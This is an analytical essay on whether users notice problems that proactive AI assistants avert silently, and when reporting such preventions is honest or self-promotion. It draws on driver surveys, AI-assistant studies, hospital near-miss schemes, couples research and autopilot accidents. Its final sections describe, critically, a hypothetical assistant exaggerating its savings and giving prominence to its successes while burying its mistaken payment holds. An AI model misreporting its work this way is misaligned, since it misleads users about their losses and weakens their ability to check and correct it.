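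Car buyers may not learn much about safety technologies at the dealership. *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018) describes earlier research in which people posing as buyers visited 18 dealerships. Only six salespeople explained the technologies thoroughly, and two gave wrong information that could have affected safety. For their own survey, McDonald and her co-authors chose registered owners of models that came with at least three such technologies as standard, so they didn't have to rely on respondents to say what was in their cars. Most of the 1,212 people who completed the survey trusted the technologies, found them helpful and wanted them in their next car, but many were wrong or unsure about what the technologies could do. Only about one in ten had looked for information on the internet.

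The Canadian drivers were just as positive. Of those who knew they had stability control, 90% believed it had made the car safer to drive, or about 57% of all the owners. Few of them can have had direct evidence that it had averted a crash. A feature can get a good reputation from advertising, expert advice or a general sense of security, so users can give it credit even if they rarely notice what it prevents.

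Drivers can feel a safety system act without understanding what it is doing. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking during hard braking, and the driver may feel this through the pedal. In a national telephone survey commissioned by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, many drivers did not know what ABS did or whether they had it. They often misinterpreted the pedal feedback, which the agency thought could lead them to react dangerously. Owners of cars with ABS had similar misunderstandings, and some evidence suggested they had more confidence in it than other drivers did. In a University of Iowa survey of more than 2,000 adults, 40% reported that their vehicle had at least once done something they did not expect, according to Safety+Health's *Most drivers confused about vehicle safety technologies*. Some of those surprises may have been a safety system working as intended.

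When stability control corrects a skid, it is even easier for the driver to credit the wrong thing. A driver who was steering hard through the bend can reasonably think that the steering kept the car on course. This would be the same mistake the typists made, though none of the driver surveys tested for it.

### What studies of AI assistants have measured

Recent studies of proactive AI assistants mostly examine whether people accept unrequested help, find it intrusive or want more of it. None of the four considered below measures how often users notice a harm that an assistant averted. In two of them, the assistant contributed through messages that participants could see, so they had little to miss.

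*Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) tested PEARL, an assistant for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. Players place signals on a board and link them so that several moving arrows don't get in each other's way. PEARL commented on every new link unless the player switched off its unrequested advice, drawing on expert notes and boards other players had built. Ten people, all with at least an undergraduate degree in computer science, played one level with PEARL and another with a display of other players' solutions, for 20 minutes each. They then filled in questionnaires and gave interviews.

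Four of the ten players complained about the interruptions, and at least five minimised PEARL or stopped using it. Average frustration was 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with the display. The players rarely objected to the content. Several liked the explanations they had asked for, but one complained of getting feedback on every update "even though you haven't finished your updates".

That complaint shows why prevented mistakes in the game would be hard to count. A half-built board may look wrong only because the player hasn't placed the next link. If PEARL points out the missing link and the player then adds it, the warning may have averted a failure, or the player may have been about to add it anyway. A count would need a record of what similar players did with the same board when PEARL gave no warning.

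The ProAgent study had 20 participants, 18 of whom had never used a proactive assistant. They rated help that ProAgent and three alternative systems had generated from recordings of their days. More than 85% agreed that ProAgent's timing was appropriate, 75% found the help useful, and 75% did not find it intrusive. Participants preferred concrete information, such as when the next train would arrive, to an offer of help. All of the questions were about help shown to participants, and none were about whether it had averted anything.

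Khan and colleagues' SpotMe study addresses this more directly because it examined how people interpret an assistant's silence. Three of the 16 participants first thought the silent assistant was delayed or waiting for a question, but changed their minds after looking at the audit view. All 16 gave at least 5 out of 7 to the statement that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how the assistant worked.

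Those were moments when SpotMe had held back, not silent preventions, but the audit result is still an encouraging sign that a record would help users notice preventions. However, moderators introduced the audit view at a set point in each session and gave people 15 to 20 minutes with it, whereas a business owner would have to think of opening such a record. In the planted-problem example, suppose one owner in five opens the record and finds the right entry, whether or not they had already noticed the problem. The noticing rate then rises from 15% to 32%. If only one in fifty does, it rises to less than 17%.

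Some SpotMe participants expected to use the record. One imagined working through a task alone and reviewing the silent decisions afterwards, and another was happier with a more reserved assistant because they could check the record. People don't always predict their own behaviour well, however.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary email tasks and asked which they would rather have AI draft. Across 750 choices, people tended to want help with emails that took effort to write, and urgency made no overall difference. But when asked afterwards what had mattered most, they ranked urgency first.

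Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which seems too strong. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so participants put the two nearly level. Urgency also came up in 66% of the final reflections but only 20% of the reasons people gave while choosing. Each reflection covered almost three times as many themes, though, which could account for most of the increase. The study is still a reason to be careful with general questions asked at the end. Users are likely to answer "Does your assistant often save you from mistakes?" with a theory about the assistant, whereas a researcher can check their answer to a specific question such as "What happened to the payment at 10:15?"

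### When "rarely" is justified

This evidence doesn't support a general claim that users rarely notice what a system averts. It suggests that people do notice when they feel the action as it happens and can see the danger. Drivers seem to notice automatic braking readily and to credit it with preventing more crashes than it can have. Users would probably respond the same way to an assistant that stops a payment with a loud alert and shows the two invoices side by side. If users feel the action but can't tell its purpose, as with anti-lock brakes, they know that something happened but may not know about the problem.

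"Rarely" is much more plausible for actions that users don't feel and have no record of, because there is so little to notice. The typists' mistake and the drivers who had never heard of stability control also suggest this. Research on couples runs into the same difficulty when one partner gives support that the other doesn't see. But nobody in these studies counted unfelt interventions and asked about each one, so we can't tell from them whether people notice 1% or 15%.

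Delay probably lowers the noticing rate further. Suppose an assistant corrects a wrong address on an insurance form in March, and the mistake would have led the insurer to refuse a claim in November. By November, even a user who saw the correction may have forgotten it. The driving surveys don't test this, because emergency braking and stability control act within moments of the harm they avert. Sometimes a delay gives the user another chance to notice, for example when an accountant goes through the year's invoices. A noticing rate should therefore be given for a set period, such as within a day or a year of the correction.

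Users can notice what a system averted if it keeps a record they can open, but how often they notice depends on how many of them open it. A large share might open a junk folder, since people look there for lost messages, while very few might open a list of held payments three menus down.

The share of averted problems that users notice would depend heavily on how many the assistant averts visibly and how many silently. Suppose users notice 90% of the problems averted visibly and 5% of those averted silently. If 20 of every 100 problems are averted visibly, users notice 22% overall. If 80 are, they notice 73%. A maker who replaced enough alerts with silent holds could therefore lower the overall rate from 73% to 22% while the assistant prevented just as many problems.

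## Whether telling users restores credit

If users miss most of what an assistant averts silently, the obvious remedy is to tell them. *Surfacing* means telling the user that the assistant averted a problem and what it did. The argument that this restores credit has three premises:

1. Users withhold credit because they don't know that the assistant averted anything.
2. A report gives them that knowledge.
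3. Users who have that knowledge give credit.

Not knowing that a problem was averted is only part of the reason people don't give credit. The voters in Healy and Malhotra's study also ignored relief spent on shared purposes, even though they could see it. Some people give credit without knowing of any averted problem, as many drivers seem to do with stability control.

A report can also leave the user unsure whether the assistant prevented a loss. Suppose the owner reads, "I held this £1,200 payment because you paid the same invoice last week." The owner now knows that the assistant acted, and can check that the money is still in the account, but can't be sure it would otherwise have been lost. That depends on what the bank and the supplier would have done. The report is still good evidence of prevention. In the earlier example, learning that a duplicate invoice had arrived raised the probability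 of prevention from 4% to 44%.

Some users won't read the report, and others won't believe it. Suppose an assistant averts 100 problems and reports them all. If users read 60% of the reports, believe 70% of those they read, and give credit for half of those they believe, they credit the assistant with 21 of the 100. These rates are invented, but they show how reporting can fail to restore most of the credit even when each step loses no more than half of it.

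Most of the relevant research is about whether people give credit for help once they know about it. That depends a good deal on the kind of help and on what the news implies about the person who was helped.

### Showing people hidden work

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, tested whether people value an automated service more when they can watch it work. They had 266 people search for the same trip on a simulated travel website. Some got results at once. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw either a progress bar alone or a progress bar with a changing list of travel sites and the fares found so far. Everyone received the same flights at the same prices.

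Participants rated the service's quality, whether they would want to use it, what they would pay for it, and whether other people would approve of it. On a 7-point scale, those who waited with the list gave it an average of 5.36, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar, a moderate effect of nearly half a standard deviation. Ratings tended to fall as the wait got longer, but the list raised them at every length of wait.

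In a second experiment, 118 people each used two sites, one that gave results instantly and one that made them wait, and then chose between them. Most preferred the slower site when it listed what it was searching (62% after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait). When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60 seconds.

Buell and Norton think people who see effort on their behalf feel they should give something back, and so value the service more. This suggests showing the duplicate check while it runs. If the check adds 15 seconds to a payment, the assistant can display "comparing with earlier payments" during that time. The owner is already waiting, so the message takes hardly any extra attention.

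However, participants were rewarding effort rather than a better result, since everyone got identical flights. The website was a simulation, so the list didn't correspond to a real search. Buell and Norton use the word "illusion" because they think the appearance of effort is enough. A display of checking would presumably improve an assistant's ratings as much in a year with no duplicate invoices as in a year with ten. It might raise the owner's opinion of the assistant without giving the owner any reason to think the assistant had prevented a loss.

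When people do the work, making it visible can affect both them and their customers. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2017) studied what happens when customers and the people serving them, such as diners and cooks, can see each other. They found in laboratory studies that customers who could see the process thought the employees were making more effort, appreciated them more and valued the service more. Employees who could see the customers felt more appreciated and were more willing to make an effort.

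Cooks who can see the diners may cook better, so the diners' higher opinion may partly reflect better food. An assistant can benefit only from users seeing its work, because the duplicate check runs the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

Unlike a prevented problem, the flights and the meals also give the customer something to judge. A traveller who doubts the search can look at the flights, but an owner who doubts the duplicate check has only the display of effort to go on, unless the assistant also shows the two matching invoices.

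### Good catches in hospitals

Hospital staff prevent harm when, for example, a nurse spots a wrong label before the patient gets the drug. Many hospitals ask staff to report such catches so that the hospital can remove the cause.

In 2003, the University of Texas System, which ran six health institutions, set up an anonymous scheme for reporting close calls. HealthLeaders Media reports that the scheme gathered only 175 reports in two and a half years. Robert Massey, a nursing director at M. D. Anderson Cancer Center, one of the six institutions, then worked with a colleague on a pilot called Good Catch. They presented reports positively, as a way for the hospital to learn, and made reporting a competition. M. D. Anderson received 2,744 reports.

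The competition had a baseball theme, according to *Enlist staff to find system flaws before errors occur*. Hospital units became teams, chose names and in some cases designed logos. The organisers also replaced the terms "near miss" and "close call", which acknowledge an error, with "good catch", which acknowledges what the nurse did well. The change resembles Dillon and Tinsley's distinction between seeing a disaster that did not occur and seeing one that almost happened, except that the new term draws attention to the person who stepped in.

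The increase was very large, but M. D. Anderson changed the name, the incentives and the encouragement at about the same time, so we can't tell how much of it was due to recognition. According to Iorio's *Good Catch Initiative*, reports of near misses rose by 47% in a similar initiative covering 45 hospitals in Arkansas. Iorio, an executive at the company that published the figure, treats the increase as an improvement in safety. It may be one, but rewarding reports could also lead people to report trivial incidents.

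A bigger difficulty in using these schemes as evidence about assistants is that the nurses reported because they had been promised credit, while the argument for surfacing depends on reports leading to credit. The nurses already knew what they had caught, and the hospitals had decided in advance to value it. So the schemes suggest that an organisation can create recognition for prevention when it sets out to, but they don't show that somebody who reads an unexpected report will be grateful.

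Staff often don't report their catches at all. In a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, described in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the previous year, and only 30.8% of those had formally reported one. The share of incidents reported was probably lower still. The nurses gave their answers in bands, such as "2–5". Taking the middle of each band, and 12 for "more than 10", suggests that they reported about one near miss in five. (Several nurses may have seen the same incident, so this is only a rough figure.)

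A nurse interviewed for *Fix and forget or fix and report* gives one reason. Somebody on a busy shift picks up the wrong intravenous fluid, realises the mistake and puts it back. The nurse had been told that this counts as a near miss, but thought that staff "would drown in paperwork" if they reported every such case. The example resembles the assistant that enters an invoice twice and then holds the second copy, because in both cases whoever created the danger also removed it. A report would help show why people pick up the wrong bag, but it would be odd to give anyone an award for putting it back.

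Writing reports takes an assistant almost no effort, so it doesn't have the nurse's reason for leaving them out, but the user still has to read them.

### Support that people don't notice

In close relationships, knowing about help can reduce its benefit. *Invisible support* is help that one partner reports giving and the other doesn't report receiving. *The Paradox of Received Social Support* (Maisel and Gable, 2009) describes a 2000 study in which Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler found that people had less depression and anxiety with invisible support than with support they noticed. Noticing help may lower a person's self-esteem or draw more attention to the problem, and some help is clumsy.

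Maisel and Gable repeated the test with 67 couples who lived together. Every night for two weeks, both partners filled in a questionnaire about their mood, their relationship, any bad event they had told the other about, and how the other had responded. On a 5-point scale, estimated sadness was 1.06 on days when neither partner reported that either had shared a concern. It was 1.12 on days with invisible support, 1.19 when only the recipient reported support, and 1.36 when both did.

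Invisible support was associated with less sadness than visible support, but not less than no support, so it is hard to say the invisible support helped. People also tend to get support on bad days, which would make support look harmful even if it wasn't. Maisel and Gable adjusted for the previous day's mood, and they cite computer simulations in which this kind of false result was very unlikely.

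Another explanation, that the complaints on invisible-support days may have been minor, is harder to exclude. In Maisel and Gable's study, an invisible-support day seems to have been one when a person reported sharing no concern but the partner remembered hearing one. Someone who had forgotten a minor complaint by bedtime would probably be in a fairly good mood whatever the partner had said. Maisel and Gable acknowledge that further work needs to find out what happens on days when partners disagree.

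Their main finding was that the quality of support mattered more than whether the recipient noticed it. They called support *responsive* when it involved understanding the other person, valuing their abilities and opinions, and making them feel cared for. The table gives the differences from days when nobody shared a concern.

| Support | Sadness | Anxiety | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed, more responsive | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
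| Noticed, less responsive | +0.28 | +0.32 | −0.48 |
| Unnoticed, more responsive | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Unnoticed, less responsive | +0.14 | +0.13 | −0.23 |

Closeness to the partner is the nearest thing here to credit, and it clearly rose only when the recipient noticed the support and found it responsive. When responsive support went unnoticed, the increase of 0.06 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Good invisible support therefore avoided the drawbacks of help but brought the helper no clear gain in closeness. An assistant that silently prevents problems is in roughly the same position.

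The same person rated the partner's response and the relationship on the same evening, which weakens the evidence for the rise in closeness. Somebody who felt warmly towards their partner would probably score both highly. For unnoticed support, the giver rated the response and the recipient rated the relationship, so one person's warm feelings can't explain that result.

Help can also have different effects in the short and long term. *When Visibility Matters* (2013) studied 61 couples, who were filmed while one partner discussed a personal goal with the other. Independent raters coded how visible the support was. More visible emotional support went with a more successful discussion when the person with the goal was very distressed, but with a less successful one when they weren't distressed. Invisible emotional support made no apparent difference to how supported they felt or how well the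 discussion went, but it predicted more progress towards the goal over the following year. The people who got it seem to have benefited without thinking they had been helped.

There is also some evidence against the idea that hiding help always makes it work better. *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment* found that women whose partners gave more invisible support had more depressive symptoms, but found no such link among men. The women's symptoms may have prompted the support, however.

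Silence about a held payment creates practical problems that tact between partners usually doesn't. A wife doesn't need to know that her husband steered a conversation away from a painful subject in order to run her life. But if an assistant holds a payment without saying so, the supplier may be waiting for the money, and the owner may plan the month's spending from a balance that is about to fall by £1,200. The research on couples is more useful as a warning that a report may restore the assistant's credit and still leave the user worse off.

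### When an AI helps without being asked

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) studied how people respond to unrequested help from an AI. They suspected that such help causes *self-threat*, the feeling that something challenges one's view of oneself as capable and successful, by implying that the person couldn't manage alone.

In the first study, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Each read one of four short scenarios in which either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor helped. In two scenarios they asked for help, and in the other two a message popped up offering to work on some ideas if they uploaded the data. Participants then rated statements such as "Makes me question my competence" from 1 to 7, along with their willingness to accept the help, how useful they expected the technology to be, and how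 strongly they would recommend that their company keep using it.

The second study, which Harari and Amir preregistered, separated offers from actions. Its 571 workers read about an AI add-on for PowerPoint. In one scenario, the user asked it for help. In another, it offered help and waited for an answer. In the third, it said, "I took the liberty of helping you with this", and attached a draft presentation.

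| Scenario | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Expected usefulness | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: colleague, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 | 5.79 | 80.5 |
| Study 1: colleague, unasked offer | 2.83 | 5.46 | 5.44 | 72.5 |
| Study 1: AI, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 | 5.31 | 66.1 |
| Study 1: AI, unasked offer | 2.70 | 4.91 | 5.08 | 57.2 |
| Study 2: AI, asked | 2.47 | 5.38 | 5.52 | 58.7 |
| Study 2: AI, unasked offer | 2.93 | 4.88 | 5.27 | 51.5 |
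| Study 2: AI, acted unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 | 5.38 | 55.6 |

Unasked help raised self-threat in both studies. In the first study, the increase was small when the helper was an AI, from 2.37 to 2.70. Whether participants had asked for the help accounted for less than 1% of the variation in self-threat, compared with about 7% when the helper was a colleague. All the averages were well below 4, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not agree that the helper threatened them. Still, willingness to accept the AI's help fell by half a point.

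Self-threat probably explains only part of that drop. Harari and Amir estimated that willingness drops by 0.42 for each extra point of self-threat. Self-threat rose by 0.33, which would lower willingness by 0.14, or about a quarter of the 0.52 drop. The rest may be due to interruption or loss of control, and Harari and Amir accept that these can operate alongside self-threat. They also measured self-threat and willingness in the same questionnaire, so people who disliked the help for some other reason may have reported both more self-threat and less willingness.

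In the second study, users responded no better when the AI offered to act than when it had already acted, though many designers would expect an offer to be received better because it leaves the decision to the user. Self-threat was 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the action, and acting is unlikely to have raised it by more than about 0.2 points relative to offering. Willingness to accept was slightly higher when the AI had already acted, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

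The effect of acting on the other measures is less clear than Harari and Amir's summary suggests. They report that acting unasked lowered all three outcomes *through* self-threat, but that is only one way acting could affect them. The overall gap between asking and acting was 3 points for recommendation and 0.14 for expected usefulness. With about 190 people in each group, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

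In the second study, whenever the AI acted unasked, it also announced what it had done. The study therefore can't separate a dislike of the action from a dislike of being told about it. People who never learn of the help can hardly feel that it casts doubt on their competence, so Harari and Amir's theory would predict that silent prevention causes no self-threat and that reporting it could.

Harari and Amir's scenarios don't involve an averted harm. They chose presentations because the work is visible to others and reflects on the person who did it, and they warn that private or routine tasks may produce less self-threat. Few owners take much pride in spotting duplicate invoices, so a report about one might not threaten them at all. But "you nearly paid this twice" comes close to accusing the user of a mistake, which an offer to help with slides doesn't do. "The supplier sent this invoice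 twice" describes the same event but attributes the mistake to the supplier. Gratitude for keeping £1,200 could also offset the self-threat, but no scenario in the study gave participants a comparable reason to be grateful.

Earlier research gives some reason for caution about expecting gratitude. Harari and Amir cite a study of help at work by Lee and colleagues, who found that unrequested help was less likely to lead to gratitude. They also describe work by Diebel and colleagues in which proactive AI support could make users less confident in their own competence, particularly when the AI displayed a high level of knowledge. If that holds for averted problems, users might respond worse to a long report that shows how clever the check was than to a short one.

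A better test would randomly assign users whose payments the assistant had correctly held to three groups. One group would hear nothing, one would be told that the assistant had held a payment, and one would also see the matching invoices. The researchers would ask all the users how competent they felt and what they thought of the assistant, then check three months later who still had automatic holds switched on. If seeing the invoices made users keep the holds but feel less competent, the assistant's maker and the user might reasonably disagree about whether showing the invoices was a good idea.

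### When reports become too frequent

Users may welcome one report but not the fiftieth. *Notification fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to notices as they become more frequent, or as more of them turn out not to matter. None of the experiments above tested it. Buell and Norton's participants saw one or two searches, and Harari and Amir's read one message.

In the puzzle-game study, several players minimised PEARL or stopped using it within 20 minutes, which is slight evidence that reports can annoy users. PEARL's comments warned about unfinished work, so they were probably more annoying than an occasional report of a problem already dealt with. The nurse's remark about drowning in paperwork was about writing reports, but a manager who had to read one every time somebody put back a wrong bag would soon have a similar complaint.

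The drawback of telling users is easiest to see for checks that find nothing. Suppose an owner makes 1,000 payments a year and the assistant announces each time that it looked for a duplicate. If each notice takes three seconds to read and dismiss, the owner spends 50 minutes a year on them. In the earlier example, the check was worth an average of £2.40 a year to each user. If the owner's time is worth more than £2.88 an hour, the notices outweigh that benefit, even though the check would be worth having without them.

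Reporting minor fixes can also make users miss important reports. Suppose an assistant reports two held payments a month and the owner reads both. It then starts reporting 60 small corrections a month, such as a missing postcode or a misspelt name, and the owner begins opening only a quarter of all its reports. The owner now reads about 15 corrections a month but misses about three of every four held payments. If one of the missed holds was a mistake, the supplier goes unpaid until somebody complains.

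Meanwhile, the owner might be impressed by the 15 corrections, or might come to think the assistant is too concerned with minor details such as postcodes. A maker who counted only opened reports would see an improvement from 2 a month to about 15, even though the owner had become less likely to learn of anything important.

Frequency is especially hard to judge because users face different numbers of problems. The tidy users in the earlier example will hardly ever have a duplicate payment, so they will never tire of reports about them. Even a chaotic user would get only one such report every twenty years on average. Notification fatigue is therefore a poor reason to keep quiet about rare, serious problems, though a much better one for frequent, minor problems.

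### When a report is worth sending

An assistant is most likely to earn credit for reporting a problem it prevented when the user would have borne the loss personally and the report shows the danger clearly enough for the user to judge. If the assistant stops a duplicate payment, showing the business owner two invoices with the same number and the record of the first payment would convince most owners. "I improved the security of your payments" gives the owner nothing to check, so an owner inclined to doubt the assistant will keep doubting it.

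It should also help if the user has asked for such checks. An owner who switches on automatic holds in January has asked for the hold that happens in June, and the report tells them the result of something they set up. This is closer to the scenarios in which Harari and Amir's participants asked for help, where self-threat was lower and willingness higher. Harari and Amir suggest letting people choose how much initiative an AI takes, possibly with different settings for different tasks, but they haven't tested whether this works. A setting that is on by default probably wouldn't have the same effect, since the owner may never have seen it.

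Telling the user about a correction is likely to do more harm than good when the correction was trivial, the user has nothing to decide, and the work is something they take pride in. Suppose an assistant fixes 30 commas in a consultant's presentation and then lists them an hour before the meeting. The consultant learns nothing important and may walk into the meeting less confident. It would be better not to mention the commas, as long as the consultant can find the changes if they want to. If the assistant had changed a sales figure from £3 million to £30 million, the consultant would need to know before presenting it, even if the news was unwelcome.

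That second case separates two reasons for reporting, which are to restore credit and to let the user correct the assistant. Both reasons often lead to the same report, but a report that restores no credit can still be worth sending because it lets the user correct the assistant.

The earlier example of 100,000 users shows how this can happen. If the assistant reported all 200 correct holds and all 1,000 mistaken ones, it would send 1,200 reports a year. At 20 seconds each, users would spend less than seven hours in total reading them. If prompt notice saves each wrongly delayed user a £10 late charge, the reports would save £10,000, not counting any benefit from reporting the 200 duplicates.

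These reports may still do little for the assistant's reputation. Five out of six will concern a payment that should have gone through, and most users who receive any report will receive only one. Even if all 200 users who kept their £1,200 became grateful, five times as many would have learned that the assistant had held up a genuine payment. Telling users would reveal the 200 successes, but a maker who relied on ratings might still remove the check.

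## When a report becomes self-promotion

An assistant should tell the user some things about an unasked action whether or not the report earns it any credit. The owner needs a way to reverse a mistaken hold, and needs to know that the £1,200 is still in the account and that the supplier is still waiting for it. If the supplier's billing has gone wrong, the owner needs to know that too, because the next duplicate may arrive as a direct debit or a paper bill that the assistant never sees.

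The warning that a hazard may return is the easiest part of the report to leave out, since the assistant has already dealt with the invoice in front of it. Aviation has some well-documented cases of what can happen when a machine compensates for a growing problem and the people in charge don't hear about it.

### Compensating in silence

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot held it level by turning the control wheel to the left, by 6 to 10 degrees at first and about 23 degrees later as the aircraft slowed. The autopilot could not use the rudder, and eventually it could no longer keep the wings level. Around the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over, and it fell 31,500 feet before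 he regained control. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) used this accident to argue that people blame automation for the wrong thing. He thought the problem was that the autopilot gave the crew too little feedback. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had instead handed the controls to the first officer, who would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the reason.

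According to the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, the crew knew about the engine trouble and the captain was watching the airspeed fall. He didn't notice the control wheel turning, which he didn't routinely look at, or the plane then banking to the right, which his instruments showed. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the coming loss of control, but it listed over-reliance on the autopilot only as a contributing factor. The probable cause, it found, was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments. His training had also recommended disconnecting the autopilot when the engine first faltered. A spoken remark about the wheel might have prevented the dive, but the captain was already absorbed in the engine problem and might have missed it.

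A fuel leak reported in 1987 supports Norman's argument better. At 35,000 feet, fuel was draining from one wing and the autopilot was quietly correcting for the imbalance. The control wheel was visibly off centre, but nobody on the flight deck noticed until the second officer mentioned a puzzling reading on a fuel gauge. He didn't know what was wrong, but his remark made the captain look around, and the crew soon found fuel streaming off the wing. Norman later took part in an informal re-run in a simulator, where a different second officer also missed the wheel, despite having read the accident report.

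A handful of incidents and a thought experiment can't show how often a remark would help, and Norman was still planning a formal experiment when he wrote. The incidents do show that people can miss information that is on display, as happened with the wheel, and much the same is true of a list of held payments that the owner never opens.

A run of successful holds may be worth reporting even when each one is not. For example, an assistant might hold one duplicate invoice from a supplier in January, three in February and seven in March. Together, these suggest that the supplier's billing system is broken, and the assistant can't stop a duplicate that the owner pays by phone. It can report the pattern in one short sentence, "This supplier has billed you twice for 11 orders since January," and the owner can then call the supplier.

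Reporting a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the cause. The 747's engine had lost power on two flights in the four days before the accident. Both times the crew restored power, continued the flight and recorded the fault in the logbook. After the first flight, mechanics inspected the engine, drained the fuel filter and checked a controller, but three days later the engine lost power again.

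Silence can also hide the failure of a safeguard. Norman describes a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after the captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made the required calls and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered calls, so his silence didn't seem alarming. If an assistant never mentions its duplicate check, the owner will notice nothing unusual when a change in the bank's data format stops the check from working. The assistant should give the owner some sign that the check is still running, though a line on a status page would be enough.

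Norman thought designers left out feedback partly because the automation doesn't need it. An engineer building a device to keep an aircraft level has finished the job when the aircraft stays level. But Norman was just as critical of the usual remedy, separate alarms that each have a fixed threshold. These tend to irritate people as much as they inform them, and he compared the result to a nagging back-seat driver.

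### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 edition, a model should stay strictly within the scope of action agreed with the user, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would help, the model should ask for it. If the user might have made a mistake, the model should check before taking any action that could have bad consequences.

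For a suspected duplicate invoice, this would presumably mean pausing the payment and asking the owner. Pausing it without telling the owner would be hard to justify, and complaining to the supplier unasked would be ruled out. In one of OpenAI's examples, when a user is having difficulties with a colleague, the assistant may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

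The same edition covered disclosure under side effects, such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files. It told models to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. Its suggested precautions before an irreversible step included keeping a clear record of what the model had done and explaining how to undo it. That is narrower than a duty to report every action. OpenAI's examples go further. When a user asks a coding assistant to fix a fault, the approved reply names the function the assistant changed and describes the change, but doesn't mention any crash the fix prevented.

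OpenAI also barred its models from pursuing their own preservation, or revenue for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this as an intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit, rather than for revenue or time on the site that does the user no good. An assistant would break that rule if it told a user about a held payment in order to sell a subscription.

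The rule does not cover other companies that build products on OpenAI's model. A bookkeeping firm that does this counts as a developer, and the model follows a developer's instructions unless a higher rule forbids it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells the assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and the assistant does so. The bookkeeping firm could probably tell its assistant to mention the money it saves people, as long as the claims were true.

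OpenAI has since revised these rules, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. Releasebot, a site that collects such announcements, reports in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) that this revision arranges the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and changes the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. The rules are only aims, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its released models did not yet fully follow them.

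### Three tests for a report

*Self-promotion* is reporting that makes the assistant look better by claiming more, or taking more of the user's attention, than the user's interests warrant. The length of a report alone therefore doesn't determine whether it is self-promotion. Three tests help distinguish self-promotion from legitimate reporting.

The *no-credit test* asks whether the user would want the sentence if it brought the assistant no credit. One way to apply it is to imagine that the owner has decided to switch to another assistant tomorrow. The owner would still want to know that a payment is on hold and why, but would have no use for a sentence about how carefully the old assistant had watched over them.

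A report can use "I" without becoming self-promotion, because an owner who wants to reverse a payment hold needs to know that the assistant placed it, not the bank. The assistant can also describe some of its abilities. If it writes "I compare each payment with the last 90 days," the owner learns that the check would miss a duplicate of an invoice from last summer. This is useful once, when the owner is deciding how much to rely on the check, but an assistant that has repeated it ten times is advertising itself.

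The *accuracy test* asks whether the harm is as likely and as large as the report claims. A statement can fail this even when every number in it is correct. The invoice really was for £1,200, but that is only the amount the assistant held. To get from there to the owner's expected loss, suppose there is a 90% chance that the invoice was a duplicate. Half of all duplicates would have led to a second payment, as in an earlier example, and suppliers refund 80% of those payments when somebody asks. The expected loss is then

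$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times £1{,}200 = £108,$$

plus the trouble of getting a refund. These rates are invented, but with anything like them, a claim to have saved £1,200 exaggerates about elevenfold.

A report passes the *prominence test* if it takes up as much of the user's attention as its usefulness to them justifies. Reading any report takes attention, and OpenAI's 2025 list of side effects even includes the user's time and money that a model uses just by generating text. If a payment is on hold, the assistant should tell the owner promptly because a supplier is waiting. Once the owner has dealt with it, a line in the payment history is enough, and a banner celebrating the event for the rest of the week would serve only the assistant.

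A report can also be less prominent than it should be. If an assistant announces its correct payment holds in a pop-up but puts its mistaken ones in the payment history, it fails the prominence test twice, because the owner needs to hear about the mistakes more.

All three tests depend on the user. An anxious owner might want a message every Friday confirming that nothing went wrong, and for that owner the message passes. But an assistant that reports every minor oddity as a narrow escape could create the anxiety that its Friday message then relieves.

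### One held invoice, reported three ways

After holding a payment, the assistant could just say "Payment held". It could add the reason: "I held the £1,200 payment to your supplier because the invoice number matches one you paid last week. Should I release it or cancel it?" Or it could announce, "I just saved you £1,200!"

| Report | Wanted without the credit? | Harm as stated? | Prominence | What the owner still needs |
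|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | Yes | No harm claimed | Fair, but the owner has to go and investigate | Which payment, why, and how to release it |
| Notice with the reason | Yes | Yes, it claims only a match | Right while the supplier is waiting | Very little |
| "I just saved you £1,200!" | No | Probably exaggerated | Too high for what it tells the owner | That a payment is on hold, and everything missing from the bare notice |

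The bare notice isn't self-promotion, but it leaves out information the owner should have. An owner with four payments due that day can't tell which one was held or judge whether the assistant was right to hold it. A report should contain at least what the owner needs to know, and no more than the tests allow.

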